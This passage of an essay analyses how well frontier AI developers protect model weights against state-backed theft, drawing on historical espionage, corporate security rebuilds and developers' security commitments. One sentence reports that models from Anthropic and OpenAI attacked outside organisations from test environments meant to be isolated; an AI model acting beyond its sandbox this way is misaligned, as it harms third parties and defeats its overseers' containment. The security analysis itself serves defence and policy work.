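Keeping the weights from criminals is therefore no evidence that an AI developer has kept them from every state, because a state with a stolen copy would have good reason to keep it from its rivals.

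### How far the comparison with weights goes

The Manhattan Project had isolated sites, armed guards and a government that could vet staff and hunt for spies, yet it lost its most important secrets. Most AI companies have far less protection. They also employ people from many countries and depend on partners whose staff they can't fully investigate, much as the Americans relied on Britain to vet Fuchs.

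Stealing model weights is easier than stealing atomic secrets in one important respect, because the thief doesn't have to understand them. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought that a major atomic spy needed specialist training as well as access and a willingness to betray the project. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents sketches of the bomb but could not supply a formula they wanted for its explosive parts. With model weights, a technician with the right access could be as useful to a spy agency as a leading scientist. The agency could also run the copy to check that it was genuine, so it wouldn't have to wonder, as Beria did, whether the material was a trap.

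On the other hand, Fuchs could memorise the principles of a bomb and carry the details in a packet of papers, but nobody can do that with terabytes of weights. Los Alamos also had to explain the bomb to the scientists designing it, whereas a developer can keep the weights file from most of its researchers.

The comparison is less favourable to the developer after the theft. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union still had to build mines, reactors and a weapons laboratory. A state that steals weights and already has suitable chips faces almost none of the wait for materials in the earlier example, and the theft saves it all the time it would have needed to train an equivalent model.

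A shortage of chips could still limit how much use a thief gets from the weights. By the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium, according to Chernyshev, while American reactors had produced about 950 kilograms. Knowing how to make a bomb did not give the Soviet Union an arsenal to match the American one. Similarly, a state with few advanced chips could run a stolen model for a small group of weapons researchers or hackers, but not for its whole economy.

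Controls on materials can fail too. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled some 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. Within a year the Soviet Union had found large deposits in its zone of Germany. Advanced chips are harder to find substitutes for, because making them takes highly specialised factories. But a state may already have bought or smuggled enough chips to run a model it could not have trained.

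The time saved by the theft then depends on how far behind the thief was. Stealing one set of weights would save only a few months for a country that already stays that close to the leaders through distillation, but it could save years for a country with no prospect of training such a model.

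## How well have organisations rebuilt their security after state breaches?

Frontier developers would have to rebuild much of their security before they could expect to stop a top-priority state operation. Google and Microsoft attempted large rebuilds after foreign hackers broke into their networks. The NSA attempted one after Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied about 1.5 million documents from its systems. The work took each of them years, even though they had more money and security specialists than almost any other organisation.

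### Google after Operation Aurora

In January 2010 Google disclosed that hackers in China had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property. The campaign, now known as Operation Aurora, had also targeted at least 20 other large companies.

At the time, Google relied on a firewall around its internal network, as most companies did. Employees could open internal applications from the office or through a virtual private network (VPN), and nobody outside the network could reach them. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) explains that an attacker who gets past the firewall can reach those applications fairly easily too.

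Google's replacement, BeyondCorp, gives nobody extra access for being on the office network. Cittadini, Beyer and Saltonstall (2016) describe its access proxy, a server that stands between employees and internal applications. The system decides whether to allow access to an application based on who is asking and which device they are using. An intruder who takes over one office computer no longer gets easy access to everything else on the network, and a stolen password is much less useful on the thief's own laptop.

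Twingate's *Google BeyondCorp* claims that the project launched in 2011 and took most of the decade. Twingate sells competing software, but Google's own publications fit this timeline. Ward and Beyer wrote in 2014 that Google was still removing the need for a privileged internal network. Saltonstall's *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive* (2017) says that Google had been moving away from VPNs "over the past few years". Google's *A new approach to enterprise security* says that by January 2021 most employees used BeyondCorp every day.

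Much of the work was moving people and older programs to the new system. Google's *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN, improve security* describes splitting the migration into small pieces, preparing service desks to help, and building tools to explain why the system had refused someone access. Unusual cases needed separate solutions. For example, some internal programs did not communicate the way websites do, so engineers had to adapt their connections to pass through the proxy.

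No break-in to Google's corporate network on the scale of Aurora has become public since. That counts slightly in BeyondCorp's favour, but a theft might never become public, and attackers have found other ways to get Google's data. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, from documents Snowden leaked, that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying data from the private links between Google's data centres. BeyondCorp controls access to applications, so it could not have stopped someone tapping a cable. Google sped up its work on encrypting those links.

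BeyondCorp also does little against an employee who misuses legitimate access. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 he had used his legitimate access to copy material from internal files into a notes program on his work laptop. He then turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

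A developer would need to isolate its weights rather than protect them the way BeyondCorp protects internal applications. BeyondCorp puts those applications on the public internet, behind strict checks, because thousands of employees need to reach them from anywhere. That makes sense for email and documents, and it would help protect the accounts of people who work with a model.

### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

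Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, a few months after Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key to read US officials' email. That month, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft's network. The group is part of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the agency behind the SolarWinds attack.

The hackers guessed the password of an old test account that did not require a second login step. They took over an old test application that still had high-level permissions in Microsoft's main network, and used it to read the email of senior executives and security staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. In March it disclosed that the hackers had used information from the stolen emails to access some of its source code.

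Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative was too new to have prevented the Midnight Blizzard breach, so the breach is weak evidence of whether the initiative works. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul. Microsoft expanded the initiative the following month, and its *Security above all else* (2024) cited both the Board's findings and the Midnight Blizzard breach.

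Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months into security, or about 31,000 person-years. An OC5 operation that employed 1,000 people for four years would take 4,000 person-years, so Microsoft put nearly eight times as much labour into defence as a state might put into one top-priority attack. A Microsoft press release (2026) gives the figure as the equivalent of 35,000 engineers.

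These numbers are Microsoft's own, and they may include security work that its engineers would have done anyway. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects the company's claim that this is the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. Microsoft halted development of its main products 22 years earlier for a security campaign called Trustworthy Computing, but did not do so this time.

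The initiative has 28 objectives. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists five as nearing completion and 12 as having made significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three as having reached their target, three as nearing completion and 12 as having made significant progress. If the total is still 28, about a tenth of the objectives reached their target within 32 months of the launch.

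Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives figures for individual measures, several of which address weaknesses that Midnight Blizzard used.

| Measure | Progress by July 2026 | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Login methods that resist phishing | 99.97% of user/device pairs | Getting in with a guessed or stolen password |
| Removing unused applications | 1.4 million removed | Taking over a forgotten application |
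| Stopping login credentials from working across security boundaries | 98.7% | Moving from a test system to the main network |
| Ending public access to internal resources | More than 732,000 resources | Attacking them directly from the internet |
| Stopping software-building systems from fetching code from unapproved sources | 83% of these systems | Slipping malicious code into a product |

Much of the effort went into dealing with old and forgotten systems. By April 2025 Microsoft had removed 6.3 million old or unused tenants, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). A tenant is one organisation's separate area in Microsoft's cloud, and Midnight Blizzard got in through one that Microsoft had set up for testing.

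Some old weaknesses remained well into the programme. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that an outdated part of Microsoft's identity system did not properly check which organisation a token came from. An attacker could have used the flaw to become an administrator of almost any customer's tenant. Microsoft fixed it within days and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. The flaw resembled the faulty token check that had helped Storm-0558 two years earlier.

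That same month, Chinese state groups used zero-days in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into customers' own servers. Because the attacks exploited a Microsoft product rather than breaching the company's internal network, they are weaker evidence about the initiative. They do show that a company with decades of products has much more to secure than its own network.

### The NSA after Snowden

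In June 2013, after Snowden's leaks became public, the NSA began 40 "Secure-the-Net" initiatives to stop another insider from doing the same. Its director wanted them finished by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of them.

The best public check on that claim is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), which the Pentagon later declassified in part. The auditors chose the seven initiatives they considered most important for security and found that the NSA had fully implemented only two. Several of the seven involve privileged users, such as system administrators, who have more access than ordinary employees.

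| What the NSA promised | What auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|
| A system of administration with different levels of access | In place |
| A count of its system administrators | In place |
| Two-person control of access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly in place, with unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited |
| A two-stage login for administrators | Partly in place, but not for all high-risk users |
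| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effectively in place |
| Fewer privileged users | The number had gone up |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | The number had gone up |

The NSA had recorded both of the promised reductions as complete. Before the leaks, it had tracked privileged users in a manual spreadsheet and did not know how many there were. It revoked some users' access and made them reapply, then reported the result as a reduction, although it had no reliable earlier figure for comparison. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General also found that the agency sometimes wrote its internal reports on an initiative after declaring it complete.

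NSA officials defended their record as "a good news story". They argued that they had made extensive progress in a short time while keeping a vast network running, and that no organisation can completely remove the risk from insiders. The auditors accepted that last point but thought the NSA could have done more. Because the auditors chose the riskiest initiatives, their results can't be used to estimate how many of the other 33 were really complete.

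The two-person rule is the most relevant of these measures for AI developers, because Anthropic has introduced a similar rule for access to its weights. General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, ordered it in response to the leaks. Five years later the agency had still not implemented it properly, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2020) listed the same failing, and ClearanceJobs' *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (2022) still listed it more than eight years after the leaks. These public summaries don't give the number of sites that failed, so compliance may have improved a good deal over that time.

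Meanwhile, insiders kept taking secrets. Harold Martin, a contractor whom the FBI arrested in August 2016, had been taking classified material home for about two decades. Prosecutors estimated that he had 50 terabytes of data, many times the size of a frontier model's weights, though they did not claim that all of it was classified. In 2017 another contractor, Reality Winner, mailed a secret report to a news website, and better checks on removable media would not have stopped her because she had printed it.

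### Counting controls

Microsoft's percentages and the NSA's 34 initiatives measure how much work an organisation has done, but a developer facing a state needs to know how likely an attack is to succeed. An attack can still be likely to succeed when almost every control is in place. Midnight Blizzard needed only one unprotected account, and at a company with a million user/device pairs, 99.97% coverage would leave 300 without the stronger login.

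Counts of closed attack routes are still useful because each closure leaves attackers fewer ways in, and they have to find the remaining routes before using them. The counts are most useful when the organisation has a complete list of its systems. Without one, a company can report that it has secured every known server while an attacker uses one that nobody remembers. An audit by the NSA's inspector general found that the agency lacked an authoritative inventory of its systems, according to MeriTalk.

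Controls also lapse after an organisation has installed them. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* distinguishes "getting green" (reaching a target) from "staying green" (continuing to meet it). New employees, servers and applications arrive every week, and each may bring back a weakness that engineers have just removed.

Microsoft now uses an AI system to look for weaknesses that an attacker could combine. Its engineers confirmed more than 90% of what the system found. This is closer to testing the defence than counting controls is, but the figure doesn't measure how many weaknesses the system missed.

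### What a frontier developer could do faster

Google, Microsoft and the NSA all had to rebuild systems that people were already using. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so their systems are younger. A frontier developer also has far fewer things that need the strongest protection, mainly the weights, the keys that guard them and unpublished research. The NSA had to enforce its two-person rule in data centres and equipment rooms at many sites. A developer could start with the few rooms and accounts from which someone can copy the weights, and it has the money to hire people to do this.

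Frequent model releases also make it easier for AI developers to rebuild their security. Microsoft can't easily drop an old product that its customers depend on, but an AI developer replaces its best model every few months. It could keep the next model only in a new, better protected environment and delete the old model once customers have moved on, without first securing every older system. This would work only if researchers gave up their old tools and ways of working when the new environment opened, and many would probably find it slower to work in.

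Other parts of the work would take a developer about as long as anyone else. It depends on chip makers to redesign AI chips to resist physical attacks, and it may not own the data centres it uses. Vetting staff and teaching them to work under tighter rules also take time, particularly in a company that is hiring quickly. An intruder may also already be inside, as one was during OPM's clean-up, and could watch the developer build its new defences.

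Timing is a more serious problem. All three rebuilds became urgent because a breach became public. Companies that quietly improved their security before a breach would attract less attention, so this pattern may be less common than it looks. But if a developer waited for a breach, its rebuilt defences would protect only later models, and after a stealthy theft it might not know that it needed to rebuild.

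## How secure are frontier developers now, and why do they not spend more?

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times first reported the security reviews that rated Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. It called the companies' systems highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones. That warning adds little to the rating, because RAND never meant SL3 to stop a capable state.

It is hard to know how much weight to give the rating, because EconoTimes' short summary of the story doesn't name the reviewers, describe their evidence or include a reply from either company. Their method matters because a reviewer who compares a company's controls with RAND's lists learns much less than one who tries to break in.

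Other estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay about models that companies use internally, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 but was judging from outside, guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, found very weak protection against espionage at some of the top developers. If these estimates are right, the leading companies rose by less than one level in almost three years.

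Developers did improve their security, though. Anthropic had two part-time security staff in early 2022 and a few dozen people by early 2024, according to Ladish. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic has adopted at least one measure from RAND's SL4 list, allowing only approved programs to run on its machines. Its limits on outgoing data are another step towards SL4, but it enforces them through the network rather than through the separate hardware that SL4 requires.

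### Guarding against spies

Much of the developers' recent publicly visible security effort is aimed at human spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation published in November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Former NSA head Paul Nakasone sits on its board. Its offices have turnstiles, "tented spaces", and different access rules for private and public meeting rooms. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own employees.

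These measures are sensible, since a top-priority operation might well plant an employee or break into a building. In the filing for its November 2026 share listing, Anthropic warned investors that people "seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted the company, and that states and competitors could pressure staff after they joined. Companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and some false applicants want only a salary, but Anthropic says the first of these risks has already occurred.

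Constantin also lists a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room among the incidents that have made Silicon Valley worry about espionage. Such a device can pick up research ideas or the names of people with access to the weights, but it can't copy the weights.

In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said he was 90% sure that Chinese spies worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). This is plausible, because a jury has convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage. But researchers don't normally see their employer's counter-intelligence files, so Coxon's figure is an opinion and weak evidence. Even if he is right, the spies may not have access to the weights.

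### Known lapses

The first four incidents in this table come from *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The last comes from CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

| Date | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | A hacker got into the internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | A wrongly configured publishing system revealed information about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview |
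| March 2026 | Anthropic | The company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | An unauthorised group used Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke in with the help of Anthropic's Claude |

None of these accounts includes a theft of weights. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview could use the model but is not known to have copied it. But it got in on the day Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would have access.

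*AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) points out that the Hacktron break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme. Companies run such programmes so that friendly hackers find flaws first, which counts in OpenAI's favour. But the break-in took only three people, far fewer than the ten professionals in an OC3 operation, and a state could presumably have found the same way in.

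Models from both companies also attacked outside organisations from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many security people would see Anthropic's error as "sloppy".

Several of these lapses were ordinary mistakes that a company could avoid without new technology. But accidental leaks are far more likely to become public than careful thefts, so these cases don't show that mistakes are the main danger.

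### What developers have promised

Anthropic's policy has changed the most visibly. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. At its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic promised to harden its security against non-state attackers and provide some defence against states. By May 2025, it tested ASL-3 security only against non-state attackers.

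Until February 2026, the policy also committed Anthropic to pause developing and deploying a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place before the model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The February rewrite removed that general commitment and separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for two kinds of model. The first could replace the few world-class specialists able to design new chemical or biological weapons. The second could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI. For the second kind, the recommendation explicitly covers attackers backed by top-tier states. But SL4 doesn't cover those states' top-priority operations,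 so the recommendation, which Anthropic calls ambitious, is a level below what stopping them would require.

Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 alone. For the first kind of model, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. For the second, it plans to keep detailed logs of its AI development and to fund research into "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers". It had begun two such research projects by April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). The public roadmap omits some details to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable but makes the company's progress harder to judge.

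Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that the company now has "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models. This is slightly overstated, because Anthropic still promises that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equivalent, it will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. However, this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it doesn't apply in a close race, when a company is most tempted to neglect security.

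Other developers' commitments are hard to compare because they use different thresholds and some are older.

| Developer | Commitment on security | State attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | At least ASL-3 protections, plus research into stronger ones | ASL-3 excludes them; the SL4 recommendation includes them |
| OpenAI, as quoted in 2026 | Extra security during development for models that have reached, or should soon reach, its "Critical" level of capability | No detailed standard for stopping them |
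| Google DeepMind, as of January 2026 or earlier | SL2 for models that make a mass-casualty attack substantially easier | SL2 is too low to stop them |
| Meta, 2025 | Protection of its most dangerous models as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Not named as the standard to meet |
| xAI, 2025 | Security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker | Excluded from the standard |

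The account of Google DeepMind's plan comes from an essay for IFP, an American think tank, by people who worked on RAND's study. A published commitment is only a minimum. Google has spent more than a decade rebuilding its corporate security, so its real defences are probably stronger than SL2.

OpenAI's commitment is unusual because it applies before a model's release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that the commitment could still miss some risky models, since a company may never fully evaluate a version built only for internal research. Such versions can be more dangerous than the public one if researchers have trained them to be better at hacking or removed their safeguards.

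### Why one company's spending buys so little

Anthropic explains its rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This argument is convenient for Anthropic, which avoids a costly pause, but the collective action problem is real.

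Suppose four developers have equally good models, and each has a 50% chance of keeping its weights from a state for two years. If the risks are independent, the chance that the state gets none of the four is 6%. If one developer spends heavily and raises its own chance to 90%, the chance that the state gets none rises only to 11%. If all four made the same improvement, it would rise to 66%. Each company can reasonably say that its own spending would hardly matter, but if none of them spends more for this reason, the state has a 94% chance of getting at least one model.

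Spending heavily on security also puts a developer behind its competitors. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. If two companies have equal budgets and only one spends that third, the other has 50% more money for everything else, including chips and researchers, and may soon have the better model. The gap would be smaller if the true cost is lower, and Ladish did not claim his guess was precise.

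Security also slows researchers down. Those on an isolated network can't freely install software, and those who need a colleague's approval to open a file have to wait for it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* urges companies to ask staff how stricter rules would affect their work, because proposals that ignore this tend not to be adopted. Staff can also leave for a rival with looser rules. In October 2025, about 600 current and former OpenAI employees reportedly sold $6.6 billion of shares, or $11 million each on average. That much money may make employees harder to bribe, but it also makes it easier for them to quit.

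Managers have to weigh these costs against a benefit they can't see, because nobody can point to the theft that an extra 200 security engineers prevented. If the company cuts the budget and a spy copies the weights without anyone noticing, the next year looks just as quiet and the cut appears harmless.

### How far the commercial motive goes

Frontier developers have a strong motive to guard their weights, because the weights are their most valuable asset. This motive probably explains much of the progress so far. OpenAI, which its investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026, can afford even a very expensive security programme.

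But the developer keeps its own copy after a theft, and how much it loses depends on who has the stolen one. A criminal who publishes the weights, or a competitor who sells access to them, could take its customers, while an intelligence service that secretly uses them to hack foreign governments would not. The commercial harm also shrinks when the developer releases a better model, even if the stolen one can still help someone build a weapon. A company therefore has a stronger commercial reason to stop the attackers that SL3 covers than those that require SL5.

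IFP's essay describes the rest as an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the company. Its example is a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in a model to use in a future war. The weakness doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it.

This example uses invented figures to show when a company stops having a commercial reason to spend more on security. In it, a theft costs the company $20 billion and costs everyone, including the company, $200 billion in total. Each step up in security lowers the chance that a theft happens within two years.

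| Step | Cost | Fall in the chance of theft | Expected saving for the company | Expected saving for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to SL3 | $0.5 billion | 30 percentage points | $6 billion | $60 billion |
| SL3 to SL4 | $2 billion | 20 percentage points | $4 billion | $40 billion |
| SL4 to SL5 | $10 billion | 20 percentage points | $4 billion | $40 billion |

The company pays for the first two steps because they save it more than they cost. It refuses the third, which would cost it $10 billion and save it $4 billion, even though the world as a whole would gain $30 billion. Ladish reached much the same conclusion without a model. He thought commercial incentives might take companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5.

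The result depends on how much a theft would cost the company. In this example, the third step pays for itself if a theft costs $50 billion, about 6% of OpenAI's March 2026 valuation. A theft that becomes public could conceivably cost that much. But if the company discovered only half of all thefts, and the others never affected its share price, each discovered theft would have to cost $100 billion, or about 12% of the valuation.

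Governments can increase a company's losses from a breach. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. Unauthorised access to restricted models was reportedly one reason for the change of policy, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. A company that has lost sales this way has another reason to prevent the next breach. But if governments penalise only the breaches that are discovered, the company also has a reason to search less thoroughly for them.

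## Will a determined state always get the weights in the end?

If companies won't pay for the strongest security, a state can keep trying until it succeeds. Some people go further and think it would succeed whatever the developers spent. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and can try for years through software, suppliers and staff.
2. Several developers have similar models, so the attacker can go after the weakest.
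3. Developers can't seal off weights that they use every day.
4. The measures that might work are so disruptive that developers will never adopt them.
5. Therefore, a state that wants the weights badly enough will get them.

This combines two different claims. If nobody can seal off weights in use, nobody can prevent the theft. But if developers are refusing to adopt measures that would work, a new law or a bigger budget could prevent it. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, half-jokingly calls people who hold either view "security doomers". He considers their position reasonable but disagrees with it.

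### Who thinks theft is inevitable?

An online commenter called jbash, who claims to have worked in formal security, says that fully state-proof security is "not a thing". If stealing the weights were among the top three aims of the entire Chinese state, jbash thinks nothing short of not creating the model would give a developer even an 80% chance of keeping them safe for two years. Against an OC5 operation, jbash makes the slightly weaker claim that it isn't reasonable to expect to protect a file in use for that long.

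jbash also predicts that companies will never adopt RAND's measures for SL5, particularly the isolated network and the supply-chain requirements. In jbash's experience, organisations that hear what they need tend to choose something much weaker and pretend it is equivalent. An anonymous commenter's experience is thin evidence, but the NSA's half-finished two-person rule fits the description.

The named specialists are mostly less fatalistic. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a Gladstone AI report based on more than 100 interviews, Harris and Harris (2025) conclude that the Chinese government has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer. They call perfect security impossible, but a former intelligence operative told them that a government could meet the SL5 standard, though it would be a "mega-project". They think states will get the weights if nothing changes,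 and they want the United States to start building secure data centres.

Harris and Harris also repeat a claim by company insiders, from an investigation that ended in early 2024, that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. If that is true, the developers of those models have already failed to protect the weights. But the insiders are anonymous, nobody has published evidence for the claim, and the claim would help to justify the large government programme that Harris and Harris are arguing for.

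Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness* (2024) that developers could barely keep out amateurs, let alone China's Ministry of State Security, and he wanted them to do better. Thiergart said in 2025 that the field was not on track even to have the option of using SL5. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* is equally pessimistic about the companies' progress but describes the problem as tractable with enough investment and a partnership with government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND for the view that companies may be unable to stop motivated states without government help.

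Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has used the likelihood of theft as an argument for publishing weights. In a 2024 open letter, he wrote that closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies would steal them. Meta was publishing its models at the time, so the argument served its interests. By July 2025 he was promising to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Fortune (2025). *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has since released more open models. Even if China would steal a dangerous model's weights, withholding them could still make sense if it kept them from others, such as criminals.

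### How much do several targets help the attacker?

Suppose each developer has the same chance of keeping its weights for two years, independently of the others. The chance that they all keep their weights falls quickly as the number of developers grows.

| Developers | If each has a 90% chance | If each has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 81% | 64% |
| 4 | 66% | 41% |
| 8 | 43% | 17% |

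If four developers each meet the two-year standard, a state therefore has a 34 to 59% chance of getting at least one model. For a 90% chance that all four keep their models secure, each would need to cut its own risk of theft from 10% to 2.6%.

It is a poor assumption that each developer's risk of theft is independent of the others', because the developers share suppliers. According to Harris and Harris, the Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers. These small chips monitor a server's hardware and keep running when the server is off. A state that compromised them might get into several developers' data centres at once.

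If each of the four developers has a 90% chance of keeping its weights, the chance that all four do is between 60% and 90%, depending on how the thefts are related. It is 66% if the thefts are independent and 60% if no two ever happen in the same period. It rises to 90% if the developers always either all keep their weights or all lose them, but the state then gets all four models in the other 10% of cases. With an 80% chance for each developer, the range is 20% to 80%, so the 41% in the table is much less precise than it looks.

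The table also assumes that all four developers face a top-priority operation. A state short of specialists might attack only one. If each developer had a 90% chance of withstanding an attack, the state's chance of success would be 10%, compared with 34% if it attacked all four. But it would look for a weak target. If three developers had a 90% chance and the fourth only 60%, a state that attacked the fourth would have a 40% chance of success, however much the other three spent on security.

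That only helps a state that will accept the model of whichever developer has the weakest security. Brundage judged in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. If so, the second- or third-best model might be enough. A state that needs one particular model, perhaps an unreleased one, can't switch to an easier target.

A failed or discovered theft could also make the remaining targets harder to steal from. In a short post on why anyone would steal weights, Dave Banerjee suggests that an attacker might have only "one chance" because developers would tighten their security afterwards, though he wouldn't be surprised if attackers had many chances. Other developers can react only if the victim notices the attack and tells them.

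Companies have asked Congress for an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate against threats including Chinese theft, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. If they shared warnings, a company that narrowly escaped an attack could help the others protect themselves. But companies that also copied each other's defences would copy the flaws in them.

A government that wants to keep every frontier model out of a rival's hands has a serious problem, because there are several targets. The number of targets matters less to a developer concerned only with its own weights, though being better defended than a competitor helps little if a state wants that developer's model in particular.

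### Does the attacker need to succeed only once?

The attacker needs only one successful theft, but a theft usually takes several steps. The intruder has to get in, stay hidden, find the weights, gain permission to read them and move them out. Suppose the developer has a 30% chance of catching and removing the intruder at each of these five steps. An attempt then succeeds only 17% of the time, even though the intruder would probably get past any single step.

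A state can recover much of this advantage by trying repeatedly. Four independent attempts, each with a 17% chance of success, give it a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough guide, because both sides would learn from each failure.

Attackers can get into a developer's internal systems quickly. According to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, a summary of a Vox report, a group of former US government employees got into Anthropic's internal messaging system in less than 12 hours. Nobody has reported that they reached the weights. In another case, an engineer was suspected of planting a recorder in a meeting room, but OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly obtained any weights. Still, the recorder was there for days before anyone found it, and a state would have used that time to plan its next step.

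Some attacks skip most of the steps in the chain. A bribed administrator may already be inside and have permission to read the file. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws that together would have let someone access the company's most valuable weights and copy them undetected. He said managers had known about them for months without fixing them. This account comes from one unnamed person, but if it is right, an attacker would have needed only two steps to steal the weights.

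A top-priority operation would also use several routes at once. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes hackers attacking the network while others recruit employees, tamper with hardware and study a building's electrical emissions. Multiplying the attacker's chances of success at each step therefore understates the risk if the developer relies on a single kind of defence. The steps have to be hard for different reasons, so that one stolen password or corrupt employee doesn't get an attacker through all of them.

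Because the weights are large, the developer has many chances to detect the last step of a theft, which is transferring them out. If the developer has a 1% chance of noticing the transfer each day, it will notice a 30-day transfer 26% of the time and a 200-day transfer 87% of the time. The developer needs to notice only once, provided it does so before the copy is nearly complete. This advantage disappears if the intruder can switch off the alarms, or if someone carries the weights out on a disk.

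A state may also give up before it has made enough attempts to succeed. It has other targets for its specialists, and each failure may expose tools it uses elsewhere. Harris and Harris want defences good enough to identify whoever attacks a data centre, so that the United States can credibly threaten to retaliate. They propose this to deter sabotage, and the threat would do less to deter a theft that leaves everything working.

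### Can developers seal off weights in use?

Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study, told AI Frontiers that nobody yet had a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure its weights could not be extracted. He compared this with cryptography, where decades of trial and error have shown that a system can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. AI developers have no comparable experience. Researchers have extracted part of an OpenAI model by sending it questions through the customer interface.

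But Nevo's point is about certainty. A developer that can't rule out a theft may still have a 90% chance of avoiding one, which is all the two-year standard requires. Brundage thinks badly designed interfaces are a solvable technical problem, and says he has not yet seen an argument that keeping weights inside a data centre is impossible.

He also points to secrets that have stayed safe while in use. Companies that vouch for the identity of websites routinely protect their private keys, even though billions of people depend on them. This is encouraging, but a device that protected weights in a similar way would be much harder to build, and Microsoft's stolen key shows that protection for keys can fail too.

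His other example, nuclear weapons, is weaker. Governments have kept them safe from thieves while holding them ready for use, but a bomb is a single object whose owner would notice if it disappeared. Weights are more like the bomb's design, which spies stole by copying it.

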